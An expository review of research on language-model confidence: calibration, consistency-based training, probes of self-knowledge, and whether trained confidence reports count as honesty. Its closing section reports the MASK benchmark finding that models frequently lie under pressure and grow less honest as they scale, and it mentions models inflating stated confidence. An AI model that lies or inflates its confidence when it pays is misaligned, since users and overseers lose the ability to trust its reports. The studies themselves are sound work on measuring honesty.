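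Tan and colleagues found that hidden states contain some information about which consistent answers are wrong. Across four models and two datasets, classifiers that read hidden states separated self-consistent errors, which a model repeats across samples, from right answers with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.86. Semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, had AUROCs of only 0.36 to 0.54. As models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors didn't become rarer, although other errors did. If that trend continues, larger models that faithfully report their consistency will express certainty in a growing share of their mistakes. The number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling, though. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers agree more often than the unmodified sampling in FUT.

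How much the two aims conflict depends on the model's earlier training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that in base models, which have had only pretraining, the frequency of an answer matches its chance of being right fairly well, even at a billion parameters or fewer. A base model that reported its consistency would thus be roughly calibrated. But the paper also found that post-training and written reasoning can each break this match. When base models reasoned before answering mathematics questions, their most common answer was nearly always right, but their samples agreed much less often, so a faithful report of consistency would have understated the chance that the answer was right. FUT starts from instruction-tuned models, so one can't assume that their consistency matches their accuracy.

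### Correcting consistency before training

Uncertainty distillation, a method from Hager and colleagues, uses an answer key to correct a model's consistency scores before training the model on them. They took 20,000 labelled questions from each of two multiple-choice datasets, MMLU and SocialIQA (questions about social situations), and sampled 100 answers to each question. They then fitted an isotonic regression to estimate how likely an answer is to be right from how often the model gave it. For example, if answers that a model gives every time are right 80% of the time, they get a label of 80% instead of 100%. They divided the corrected scale into five equal parts, each with its own confidence phrase, and trained the model to add these phrases to its answers.

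The table compares the trained models with the original models given the same prompt, and with semantic entropy calculated from 20 samples per question.

| Model and questions | AUROC, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, 20 samples | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.743 | 0.548 | 0.646 | 53.2% | 61.3% |
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.693 | 0.587 | 0.667 | 60.1% | 63.7% |
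| Llama-3.2-3B, SocialIQA | 0.784 | 0.545 | 0.601 | 65.3% | 68.5% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.632 | 0.539 | 0.603 | 71.2% | 72.1% |

A single reply from a trained model ranked answers better than 20 samples did. Hager and colleagues report no notable drop in accuracy, but Llama lost 8.1 points on MMLU. They also used the answer key to choose training answers, keeping the correct answers and at most one wrong answer per question. Eikema and colleagues warn about this kind of new task knowledge, though here it didn't prevent a loss of accuracy.

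The correction helps most on questions the model hasn't seen before. FLAN-T5 had already trained on the questions used for the correction, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.873, slightly below the 0.892 of its recalibrated token probabilities. Instruct-T5 hadn't seen the questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.667 for its recalibrated token probabilities.

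Isotonic regression can't solve the York problem, because it never reverses the order of two labels. If the model always gives the wrong answer York, the label for York will be at least as high as the label for any right answer the model gives less often. The correction makes the labels accurate on average, but they are still ranked by consistency.

### A thousand accuracy labels

EliCal (Elicitation-Then-Calibration) can change the ranking, because it trains on consistency first and then on accuracy. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, collected about 568,000 questions from five datasets and sampled 20 answers to each. Each question's consistency label is the share of those answers that mean the same as the model's most probable answer. The model trains first on these labels, then on 1,000 questions labelled with the share of its 20 answers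 that were right.

EliCal adds LoRA matrices and a linear layer that outputs a confidence score, rather than training the model to write its confidence. The layer reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answers. The original weights stay frozen, so the unchanged model can still produce the answer. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on the five training datasets and five others.

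| Source of confidence | AUROC, in-domain | ECE, in-domain | AUROC, out-of-domain | ECE, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.672 | 0.37 | 0.671 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.736 | 0.16 | 0.702 | 0.27 |
| Trained on consistency only | 0.712 | 0.13 | 0.697 | 0.24 |
| Trained on 1,000 accuracy labels only | 0.734 | 0.15 | 0.773 | 0.12 |
| EliCal | 0.844 | 0.05 | 0.845 | 0.06 |

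The model trained only on consistency predicted correctness almost as well as agreement among 20 samples, but it also performed poorly where agreement was a poor predictor. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, agreement had an AUROC of 0.554 and the model had 0.544. Adding the 1,000 accuracy labels raised this to 0.821, compared with 0.762 for a model trained on those labels alone, so learning from consistency helped even though consistency barely predicted correctness on this dataset. On TriviaQA, EliCal's AUROC was 0.875, slightly below the 0.902 for agreement.

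Training on accuracy labels for all the questions gave an in-domain AUROC of 0.862. Ni and colleagues say that EliCal reaches about 98% of this upper bound, but the figure is 95% when measured from chance (an AUROC of 0.5). The improvement was smaller for Llama-3-8B, where EliCal's in-domain AUROC was 0.795, compared with 0.774 for agreement among samples. The label count is also somewhat misleading, because the researchers used the in-domain test set, which has about 38,000 graded questions, to choose which version of each trained model to keep. They did this for every method, so the comparison between them is still fair.

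The consistency labels don't require many samples. With two samples per question instead of 20, EliCal's in-domain AUROC was still 0.844, presumably because training on so many questions averages out the noise in each label. The larger limitation is that EliCal produces one confidence score per question, before the model answers. If the model sometimes says York and sometimes Glasgow, both answers get the same confidence, whereas a model trained with FUT hedges each one separately.

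### Rewarding both aims, or changing the answers

Liu and colleagues combine the aims through reinforcement learning. Their model gives a numerical confidence for each sentence. It earns rewards for matching the consistency of its samples, for answering correctly and for being calibrated. It also predicts how faithful its confidence numbers are. If a response is more faithful than average, training strengthens the faithfulness part of its learning signal by a factor of

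1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − measured faithfulness)²

The factor is 2 for a perfect prediction and 1 for the worst. Liu and colleagues report that the method improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning and preserved accuracy and calibration across ten tasks. A separate language model then turns the numbers into varied hedges instead of FUT's fixed phrases.

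Adding a reward for matching consistency to a reward for matching correctness reduces the conflict between them but can't remove it. Suppose a model is fully consistent on 100 questions and gets 80 of them right. If training gives equal weight to the squared error between its stated confidence and its consistency, and between its stated confidence and the outcome, its best report is 90%. That is neither faithful to its consistency, which is 100%, nor calibrated to its accuracy, which is 80%.

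*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains the model's answers instead of its stated confidence. It rewards each sampled answer based on both its correctness and its agreement with the other samples, which changes how often the model gives each answer. If the training worked perfectly, right answers would become consistent and wrong ones would vary across samples, so consistency would match accuracy. This means giving up the goal of preserving the model's original beliefs, and a user would still have to sample several answers to see how confident the model is.

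## Self-knowledge or learned question difficulty

A model whose stated confidence becomes more accurate with training may have learned to detect whether it knows a particular answer, or it may have learned which kinds of question it usually gets wrong. An outsider could learn the latter just as well from the model's graded answers. Calibration and AUROC can improve in either case. Lin and colleagues' tests with GPT-3 ruled out only a simple version of the second explanation, in which confidence depends on features such as the number of digits.

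### Predicting accuracy before answering

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on a question before answering it. The questions were multiple-choice and came from MMLU-Pro, from MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and from a set of arithmetic problems. The models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of each option directly. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are on one option, right or wrong:

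consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and log M when all options are equally likely. Suppose a model has to choose the first UK city to be European City of Culture from four options. If it gives York 97% and the other three, including the correct answer, Glasgow, 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01.

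Yax and colleagues added LoRA matrices and a linear layer that turns the last hidden state into a number between 0 and 1. They trained this number to approach the original model's accuracy on each question. They kept whole topics out of the training set, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology, for example, was tested on ophthalmology.

Before training, the models' stated percentages had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the readout from the linear layer had a correlation of 0.73. The two figures measure different kinds of report, because the second comes from a probe on a fine-tuned network that no longer answers questions, and the model never puts that readout into words. Cacioli's experiments showed how far a score read from a model's probabilities can differ from the number the model writes. The ten-model study therefore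 shows how well fine-tuning can extract a signal of correctness, but it doesn't show whether a model can learn to state that signal.

### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

The readout was trained on accuracy but sometimes tracked consistency more closely. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, its correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The largest errors came on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, because the readout was still high. The readout also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of guessing among four options. To predict less than that, the network would need some sign that the model's preferred option was wrong.

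The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where the same model's readout correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Across the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher than the correlation with consistency on arithmetic, and 0.12 lower on the medical and MMLU-Pro questions.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training set included addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers as well as harder multiplication. The ophthalmology test had no training questions that similar. To check this explanation, they tested each model on all the datasets. Models trained on arithmetic followed consistency more closely than accuracy when they moved to medical or MMLU-Pro questions. Models trained on those questions followed consistency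 everywhere, including on arithmetic, so arithmetic as a subject can't by itself explain the exception.

The same pattern appeared among individual questions. The researchers used embeddings to measure how far each test question was from its 100 nearest training questions. The further away a question was, the more the readout tended to match consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

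The two signals also emerged at different times. On the medical and MMLU-Pro questions, the readout followed consistency early in training. Later it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the held-out topics. The networks had apparently memorized how the model did on particular questions. On arithmetic, the readout began following accuracy almost immediately, on both training and test questions.

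Yax and colleagues call the first signal first-person metacognition, because the network uses how concentrated its own beliefs are. They compare the second to third-person metacognition, in which a model learns from its past results where it does well, as an outside observer would. This second kind is limited to what those results cover. First-person metacognition is available for any question, which would explain why it appears early and transfers.

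### Other readings of the two signals

A readout that follows consistency may still have learned to predict accuracy as well as it can. Suppose it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones but can detect how concentrated the model's probabilities are. Accuracy tends to rise with consistency, so the readout's best estimate of accuracy is some function of consistency, and that estimate will correlate better with consistency than with accuracy. A more important test is whether the readout predicts accuracy better than consistency does. In the medical example, the readout's correlation is 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. If the readout added nothing to consistency, consistency's own correlation with accuracy would be about 0.86 (0.81 / 0.94). A lower figure would mean that the readout contained extra information about correctness.

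The arithmetic result has another possible explanation too. An accuracy label depends on which option is right, so training on 108,000 labelled problems could have improved the network's arithmetic. A network that can find the right product can use the probability the original model gives it, without having learned anything about the model's record. Yax and colleagues also repeated the training with the linear layer in the middle of the network. The readout still followed consistency on the medical and MMLU-Pro questions, but it lost most of its preference for accuracy on arithmetic. Either explanation could account for this, since comparing a model with its record and solving a multiplication might both need the later layers.

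Accuracy learning sometimes carries over to other datasets, too. The confidence score that Ni and colleagues trained for Qwen2.5-7B with EliCal, also read before the model answered, predicted correctness much better than agreement among sampled answers did, even on datasets outside its training set. The training and test sets both consisted largely of factual questions, so they may be similar, but the readout had clearly learned more than how consistent the model's answers were.

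The name "first-person" also implies that the signal is specific to the model itself, which the study doesn't test. Another model might be able to predict how concentrated Qwen's answers will be, because most models give scattered answers to obscure questions. Testing this requires measuring how well another model predicts the same thing.

### Letting another model predict

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran this test with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. They used LoRA to train each model to predict whether an answer to an MMLU question was right, once on its own graded answers and once on the other model's. The predictor output yes or no, and its confidence was the probability of "yes". In a second version, the predictor received only the question.

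| Whose correctness | Answer | Accuracy, Llama predicting | Accuracy, Qwen predicting | AUROC, Llama predicting | AUROC, Qwen predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Shown | 80.7% | 84.4% | 0.788 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Hidden | 77.6% | 78.2% | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen | Shown | 84.4% | 84.6% | 0.784 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Hidden | 82.8% | 83.1% | 0.732 | 0.763 |

With Llama's answers shown, Qwen predicted their correctness much better than Llama did. But Qwen also gets more MMLU questions right (83.5% against 78.3%), so it can grade Llama's answers using what it has learned about the subject. That would give it an advantage even if Llama had private information about itself. When the answer is hidden, the predictor can't grade it and has to estimate from the question alone how well the other model will do.

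Xiao and colleagues conclude from the hidden-answer results that the models have little self-knowledge, since Qwen and Llama predicted each other's correctness about as accurately as their own. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this, because always predicting "right" would have been as accurate as any of the trained predictors, at about 78.3% for Llama and 83.5% for Qwen. AUROC is more informative. Qwen's AUROC was 0.031 higher than Llama's for predicting Qwen's correctness and 0.006 higher for predicting Llama's, which hints at a small benefit from predicting oneself. With about 3,500 test questions, a difference this small could be due to chance.

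Hiding the answer also removes any trace of how the model reached it, such as a close choice between York and Glasgow. Several of the best probes in other experiments read the hidden states after that choice. But when a model checks an answer it can see, the belief that led it to answer York will also make York look right. This may be why Gemma3-4B, without any training, predicted its own correctness less well (AUROC 0.587) than that of four other models (0.633 to 0.736). Qwen3-8B, the strongest predictor in the same test, predicted the correctness of each of the other models, including Gemma3-4B, better than that model predicted its own.

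The researchers then trained a single Qwen3-8B model on graded answers from eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. Having eight times as many training examples probably helped. But it also predicted the correctness of Phi-3-mini, which wasn't among the eight, with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini itself. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the answering model lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor learned about correctness evidently applied to language models in general.

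### Questions on which models disagree

Two models can predict each other's correctness well because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. So a probe on Llama's hidden states can predict many of Gemma's errors by detecting that Llama lacks the answer. If each model had a private signal of its own success, Llama's signal would also predict Gemma's success on most questions, and a comparison over the whole test set would not reveal either signal.

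The researchers fitted linear probes to the hidden state at the end of the question in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full test sets, a probe on a model's own states did not consistently outperform the best probe on another model's states. They then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't refit the probes on these questions, because one model's failure there always means the other's success, and a new probe could have exploited that.

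On the disputed factual questions, the model's own probe did better than the outside probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics it had no advantage, and on one dataset of school-level problems the outside probes usually did better. Ashuach and colleagues report a factual advantage of about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. When they added a 32-billion-parameter model to the outside observers, the advantage in AUROC was between 0.015 and 0.034, and in two of the nine cases it was no longer statistically clear. The published figures also imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the disputed factual questions, so any private information in the hidden states barely predicted which ones a model would get right.

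Choosing disputed questions also handicaps the outside probe. If Llama's hidden states indicate that Llama knows the answer, a probe fitted on ordinary questions will predict that Gemma knows it too. On disputed questions, Gemma is wrong whenever Llama is right, so the same evidence misleads the probe. Several of the outside probes scored at or slightly below chance. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions alone would have hurt both kinds of probe equally. That is a fair reply to the objection that these questions are simply more difficult, but it doesn't remove the handicap. The result still suggests that some of the signal differs from model to model, since a fully shared signal would have served both probes equally well. But the size of the gap doesn't show how much a private signal would help on ordinary questions, and on the full test sets it helped very little.

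The location of the gap fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. It was near zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. In another test, the models received only the names and nouns from each question. Probes on the resulting hidden states kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets, so much of the signal is about the question's subject. That signal could still reflect either the model's own knowledge or the question's general difficulty, because a name can be unfamiliar only to this model or obscure to everyone.

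Choosing the outside observer is also difficult. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model always resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it may predict itself best without any special access to its own state. This is their objection to an earlier experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, in which models trained to predict properties of their own replies did so better than other models trained on the same replies.

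Song and colleagues controlled for similarity by comparing 21 open models, including copies of one model that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured which of two sentences each model assigned a higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. The models had no special training for this. A model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-identical model. The test covers grammar and word prediction, so it doesn't show that models lack information about whether they know a fact. But it does set a stricter standard for the factual advantage. Ashuach and colleagues compared Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, which differ in their training data, and a probe on a closer relative might have matched the model's own.

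### Stated confidence in 20 models

A model's hidden states could contain private information that the model never states. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, studied only what models say. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a yes or no on whether they could answer each question, before the models attempted it. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge its own chances on a particular question without trying to solve it, beyond what all models can tell about the question's difficulty.

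Moran and Whiting compared models in pairs. If one model says it can answer a question and another says it can't, the first should be more likely to get it right. They found little sign of this. The average rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was 0.037 on factual questions from SQuAD and 0.072 on competition mathematics (0 means no relationship). A strong model that mostly says yes and a weak one that mostly says no will produce a positive correlation even if neither can judge individual questions. When they compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every dataset except competition mathematics.

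The exception came mainly from pairs in which only one model had been trained in reasoning. The reasoning models often solved the problem in their reply to the confidence question and then reported whether they had succeeded. Moran and Whiting exclude this from metacognition by definition. A user has little reason to exclude it, because a rating based on an attempt can be useful, but the mathematics result therefore provides little evidence about what a model can tell without attempting the problem.

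For one or two representative models on each dataset, they also compared the model's own judgement, averaged over 20 samples, with the average of single judgements from all the models. The group average predicted the model's correctness better in six of seven comparisons. For GPT-4o on competition mathematics, the group average had an AUROC of 0.742, compared with 0.630 for GPT-4o's own judgement. This doesn't show that a model's own judgement is worthless, because averaging over many models cancels their individual mistakes. Testing that would require combining the model's own judgement with the group average to see whether the prediction improved.

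The study leaves open what training might achieve, because none of the models had been fine-tuned for the task and they had to answer yes or no, which doesn't capture degrees of confidence. The models do seem to generate more information than their final yes or no conveys. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple regression on the wording of their reasoning about confidence predicted correctness better than the sampled judgements did. Its features included the length of the reasoning and words like "maybe" and "stuck". However, the regression had learned from graded answers, an advantage the models didn't have.

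### Explanations that only the model can give

The best evidence for privileged self-knowledge comes from a different kind of report. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the second model's mistakes that the explanation removes:

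gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, because errors fall from 20% to 14%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation by a model from another family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, which gained 35.9% from their own explanations and 31.7% from the substitutes. Reasoning models could have copied their explanations from the reasoning they had just written. The Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, but it was still statistically clear.

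This test rules out the possibility that any competent explanation would have been as informative, but the similarity that Song and colleagues warn about could still explain the result. A model that usually gives a lot of weight to chest pain will tend to mention it when explaining a diagnosis, even if the model has no access to how it made that particular diagnosis. The outside explainers also saw only a single decision, and their explanations might have been as informative if they had seen a record of the model's earlier decisions.

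Even if the advantage is real, it may not extend to judging correctness. A model could be the best source on how it weighs a patient's symptoms, because it does the weighing, but whether York was a City of Culture in 1990 is a fact about the world that its internal state can't settle. In a first test, Mayne and colleagues found a weak link between the two kinds of report, with explanations tending to be more informative when the model stated higher confidence.

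### Training on a model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether models can predict how often they will behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a right answer when a user objects. Most of their nine tests concern behaviour, but one measures accuracy by subject. On that test, the relative difficulty of subjects was so similar across models that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. A model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the average accuracy of the other models. When models saw the exact questions and predicted their own accuracy, the correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.40 when they made the same prediction for "capable AI agents in general".

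These figures show why self-knowledge is hard to find in tests of correctness. If nearly all the variation between subjects is shared between models, a model could know its own peculiarities perfectly and gain almost nothing from it. Self-knowledge could help more on individual questions, since the models that Ashuach and colleagues compared disagreed on 20–25% of them. Failing to find self-knowledge in averages by subject is therefore weak evidence that models lack it.

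Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. Each became much better at predicting how it behaved on held-out categories of the same kind of test, but the training also changed how the models behaved. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so they partly described the model as it was before training. The researchers give Llama-3.3-70B as the main example of this because its behaviour shifted most, but in their published results its predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74).

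The gains also did not carry over consistently from one kind of behaviour to others. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models, as Binder and colleagues had, to predict properties of their own replies to single prompts. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of property rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, well above the 43.2% it would have got by always choosing the most common answer. But its predictions of how often it behaves in certain ways barely improved, with an average correlation of 0.18 before training and 0.19 after.

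Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize, as an explanation, that a model already represents a property of its next reply in the computation that produces the reply, so training only has to connect that property to the output. They suggest that no single computation represents a rate across many situations, so a model can only memorize it. Yax and colleagues found a similar division, in which consistency on the current question transferred widely but knowledge of past accuracy transferred only to questions similar to the training data.

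The shift in behaviour is also a practical problem for confidence training, because labels made from a model's old answers describe the old model. In Cacioli's Gemma experiments, both answers and accuracy changed. A fair test of self-knowledge would therefore collect new answers after training. It would then compare the model's stated confidence with that of a closely related model trained on the same questions, answers and labels. Both models would be scored on the full set of questions and on those where they disagree. If the related model did equally well on both sets, learned question difficulty could explain the improvement. If the model did better only where the two disagree, it would have some knowledge of itself, but users would rarely benefit from it.

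## Whether trained confidence reports count as honesty

A model like Qwen3-14B might answer "York" with a stated confidence of 85% before training on probe scores and 66% afterward. The new number is less misleading, but whether it is also more honest depends on what honesty requires, and researchers hold confidence reports to at least four different standards.

### Four standards

The most familiar standard is accuracy about the world, which calibration and discrimination measure. Nearly all the experiments are relevant to this standard. The most directly relevant are those that use graded answers, such as Cacioli's work with accuracy labels for Gemma 3 4B, and ConfTuner and RLCR, which use scoring rules.

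Another standard is faithfulness, which means that a model's stated confidence matches its internal state. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning aims for this match and treats answer consistency as the internal state. Xi and colleagues measured the match by comparing their trained models' stated confidence with probe scores.

A stricter standard is causal dependence, meaning that the report changes when the internal state changes and everything else stays the same. Cacioli's patching experiment is relevant to this standard, as is Miao and Ungar's steering method, although in the steering method the researchers' own software links the internal state to the report.

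Finally, an honest report should stay the same even when misreporting would be rewarded. None of these training experiments tested that. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a prompt's tone can inflate stated confidence without improving how well it matches token probabilities. Asking a model to reflect its internal probabilities didn't by itself make its stated confidence track them. If tone can shift stated confidence, incentives may well shift it too, though this is only indirect evidence.

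A model can meet one standard and fail the others. For example, a model that reports its internal state faithfully to a neutral questioner might still claim 95% confidence when writing a sales pitch.

### The case for calling it honesty

The main argument for calling trained confidence reports honest comes from Yona and colleagues' 2026 paper on hallucinations. They distinguish faithful uncertainty, which requires a model's output to match its internal state, from eliminating errors, which would require the output to match the external world. They call faithful uncertainty "a form of honesty" because the model represents its knowledge accurately and doesn't project false confidence. They compare the model to a doctor whom patients trust, even though she doesn't know everything, because she separates a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis she is still testing.

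On this view, each hedge has a checkable meaning. "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means it might give a conflicting one. Calibration doesn't give a hedge on a single answer such a definite meaning.

Yona and colleagues also argue that the goal is achievable. A model can't report errors that it doesn't represent internally. They cite an experiment in which models learned to confess to deliberate safety violations but not to hallucinations, which they take as a sign that the models lacked the necessary information. A model's confidence, by contrast, can be computed from its weights, so a model could in principle learn to state it without knowing how well that confidence corresponds to the truth.

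A model can in principle report how consistent its answers are, but it may not do so accurately in practice. It has to state in one reply what researchers measure by sampling many answers, and the hedges produced by Faithful Uncertainty Tuning only partly matched the consistency of the model's answers. A faithful report can also mislead, as when a model is consistently wrong about York and so expresses high confidence in a wrong answer.

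Yona and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. A model might learn to sound uncertain by following a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, without using its internal state. Its hedges could still match that state fairly well, because models tend to be unsure about rare names. Yona and colleagues therefore call for causal tests, so part of what they want from an honest report is that it causally depends on the model's internal state.

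### Where the target comes from

One objection is that a program, rather than the model, wrote the honest-looking 66 into the York reply used for training. The same procedure can teach overconfidence as readily as calibration. Xi and colleagues looked at the quarter of TriviaQA questions where the original model's stated confidence most exceeded the probe score. On these questions, the stated confidence of the model trained on probe scores differed from the probe score by an average of 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a model trained on the original numbers.

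A natural reply is that people also learn calibration from feedback. Suppose a weather forecaster finds that it rained on only half the days when she forecast an 80% chance of rain. She lowers her numbers on similar days, and nobody calls her later forecasts insincere just because her records prompted the change. People also learn from others what "probably" means.

This answers the objection as stated, because where a scale comes from doesn't determine whether someone uses it sincerely. Outside labels also exist only for the training questions, so the model has to compute its confidence on a new question from something else. When Cacioli trained Gemma on shuffled labels, its confidence on new questions was no better than chance, so a model can't usefully carry arbitrary labels over to new questions.

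But the comparison with people is loose. The forecaster sees outcomes and works out her own correction, whereas a model trained on probe scores is given the numbers to report. Training with scoring rules is closer to her situation, because it scores the confidence that the model stated. It also rewards the model for using any feature that predicts correctness, including the question's topic, so even this training offers no special assurance that the report reflects the model's internal state.

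Another difference is that fine-tuning might change a model's stated confidence without changing its decisions, whereas a forecaster who comes to think rain is less likely will usually also be less inclined to carry an umbrella. Kumaran found that, before such training, stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. One could test whether a trained model withholds more of the answers that it now rates at 30%. If it commits to them as readily as before, the new number has little effect on what the model does.

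### Two models that say 66%

So where the labels came from matters less than how the model produces its stated confidence on a new question, and calibration scores can't always show that. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about cities, getting 66 right, and 100 about chemistry, getting 90 right. One model's stated confidence depends on a part of the hidden state that reflects how strongly it recalled the answer, while the other's depends only on the topic. In this test, recall happens to be weak on every city question and strong on every chemistry question, so both models state 66% for all the city answers and 90% for all the chemistry answers, and their calibration scores are the same.

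If they also get the same questions right, both have an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.157 and an AUROC of 0.675. Their confidence numbers also have the same correlation with any probe score. No further analysis of the 200 replies could distinguish the models.

Researchers could test this by changing the internal state while keeping the text of the question and answer the same. They could take a city question from outside the test that the models recall well, and copy the part of the hidden state that reflects recall into each model's run on the York question.

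| Stated confidence in York | Normal run | Strong recall copied in |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads its recall | 66% | 90% |
| Model that reads the topic | 66% | 66% |

The hidden state includes the topic as well as recall, so copying the whole state from a chemistry question would raise both models' confidence. Replacing the whole state at the confidence position, as in Cacioli's patching, therefore can't separate the two models. The copied state should come from a question with the same topic but different recall. A second test should change the topic while keeping recall fixed.

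A simpler test is to ask about cities that the models know well. The model that bases its confidence on its recall would state 90%, and the other would stay at 66%. But a model that bases its confidence on the topic and the city's fame would also pass, so researchers would then need questions that separate fame from recall. Comparisons with other models can rule out some of these shortcuts. An intervention can bypass them if researchers have correctly identified the part of the model's internal state that reflects recall.

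A user who sees only ordinary city and chemistry questions is served equally well by the model that bases its confidence on the topic and the one that uses its internal signals. But if a developer trains both on an encyclopedia of cities and their accuracy on city questions rises to 90%, the confidence of the model that uses its internal signals should rise with its recall. The topic-based model will still report 66%, which is 24 points too low. Yona and colleagues describe a related problem with fine-tuning data. The examples are fixed, but the right hedge depends on what the model can currently recall. Labeling a fact "I don't know" when the model can recall it teaches the model false uncertainty.

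### Calibration and sincerity

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that calibration is a mathematical property, not a virtue of communication. DeVilling imagines a model that has 70% internal confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but every reply reads "The answer is X", so the user never learns about the 30% chance of error.

This objection applies to calibration that users can't see, and training a model to state its confidence addresses it. DeVilling proposes something similar. A model would state answers plainly above 90% confidence, add a qualification between 60% and 80%, and state its uncertainty first below 60%. It would give the York answer, at 66%, and add that it isn't certain.

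The paper's argument also supports some of the training methods. DeVilling draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. DeVilling applies this account to models trained on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer fluent, confident replies, and argues that we can judge such models by how their statements function, without attributing beliefs to them. By this test, confidence reports trained with a scoring rule are no longer indifferent to the truth, because the reward for a stated number depends on whether the answer was right.

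A visible, calibrated confidence number can still be insincere. Suppose a doctor truthfully tells every patient that 66% of her diagnoses are correct. If she is nearly sure of one diagnosis and guessing at another, she is withholding what each patient most needs to know, which is how sure she is of that patient's diagnosis. A model that gives its average accuracy after every answer does the same if its hidden states contain information that separates answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. This is a reason to ask that stated confidence match the model's internal state as well as be calibrated.

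DeVilling's own measure doesn't exclude such reports. It divides the expected assertiveness of a model's output by the expected support for it in verifiable sources, and the ideal ratio is 1. If one averages both over many answers, a model that sounds 60% sure of everything can get a ratio of exactly 1 even when half its claims have 90% support and the rest have 30%. DeVilling offers the ratio as a guiding principle, not a finished metric.

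### Beliefs under pressure

Honesty in people usually includes telling the truth when a lie would help. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests this in language models. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation, such as writing a press statement, where saying something false would serve some purpose. Other prompts ask about the claim neutrally, three times directly and, for yes-or-no claims, twice indirectly. If the neutral answers are consistent, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief. A statement under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie.

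Accuracy is scored separately, by comparing the model's belief with the known answer. A model that believes York was the City of Culture and says so under pressure is honest but inaccurate. Across 27 models available by early 2025, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Among the ten models whose rates the paper lists, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Those models are long out of date, but the results show that more accurate models aren't necessarily more honest.

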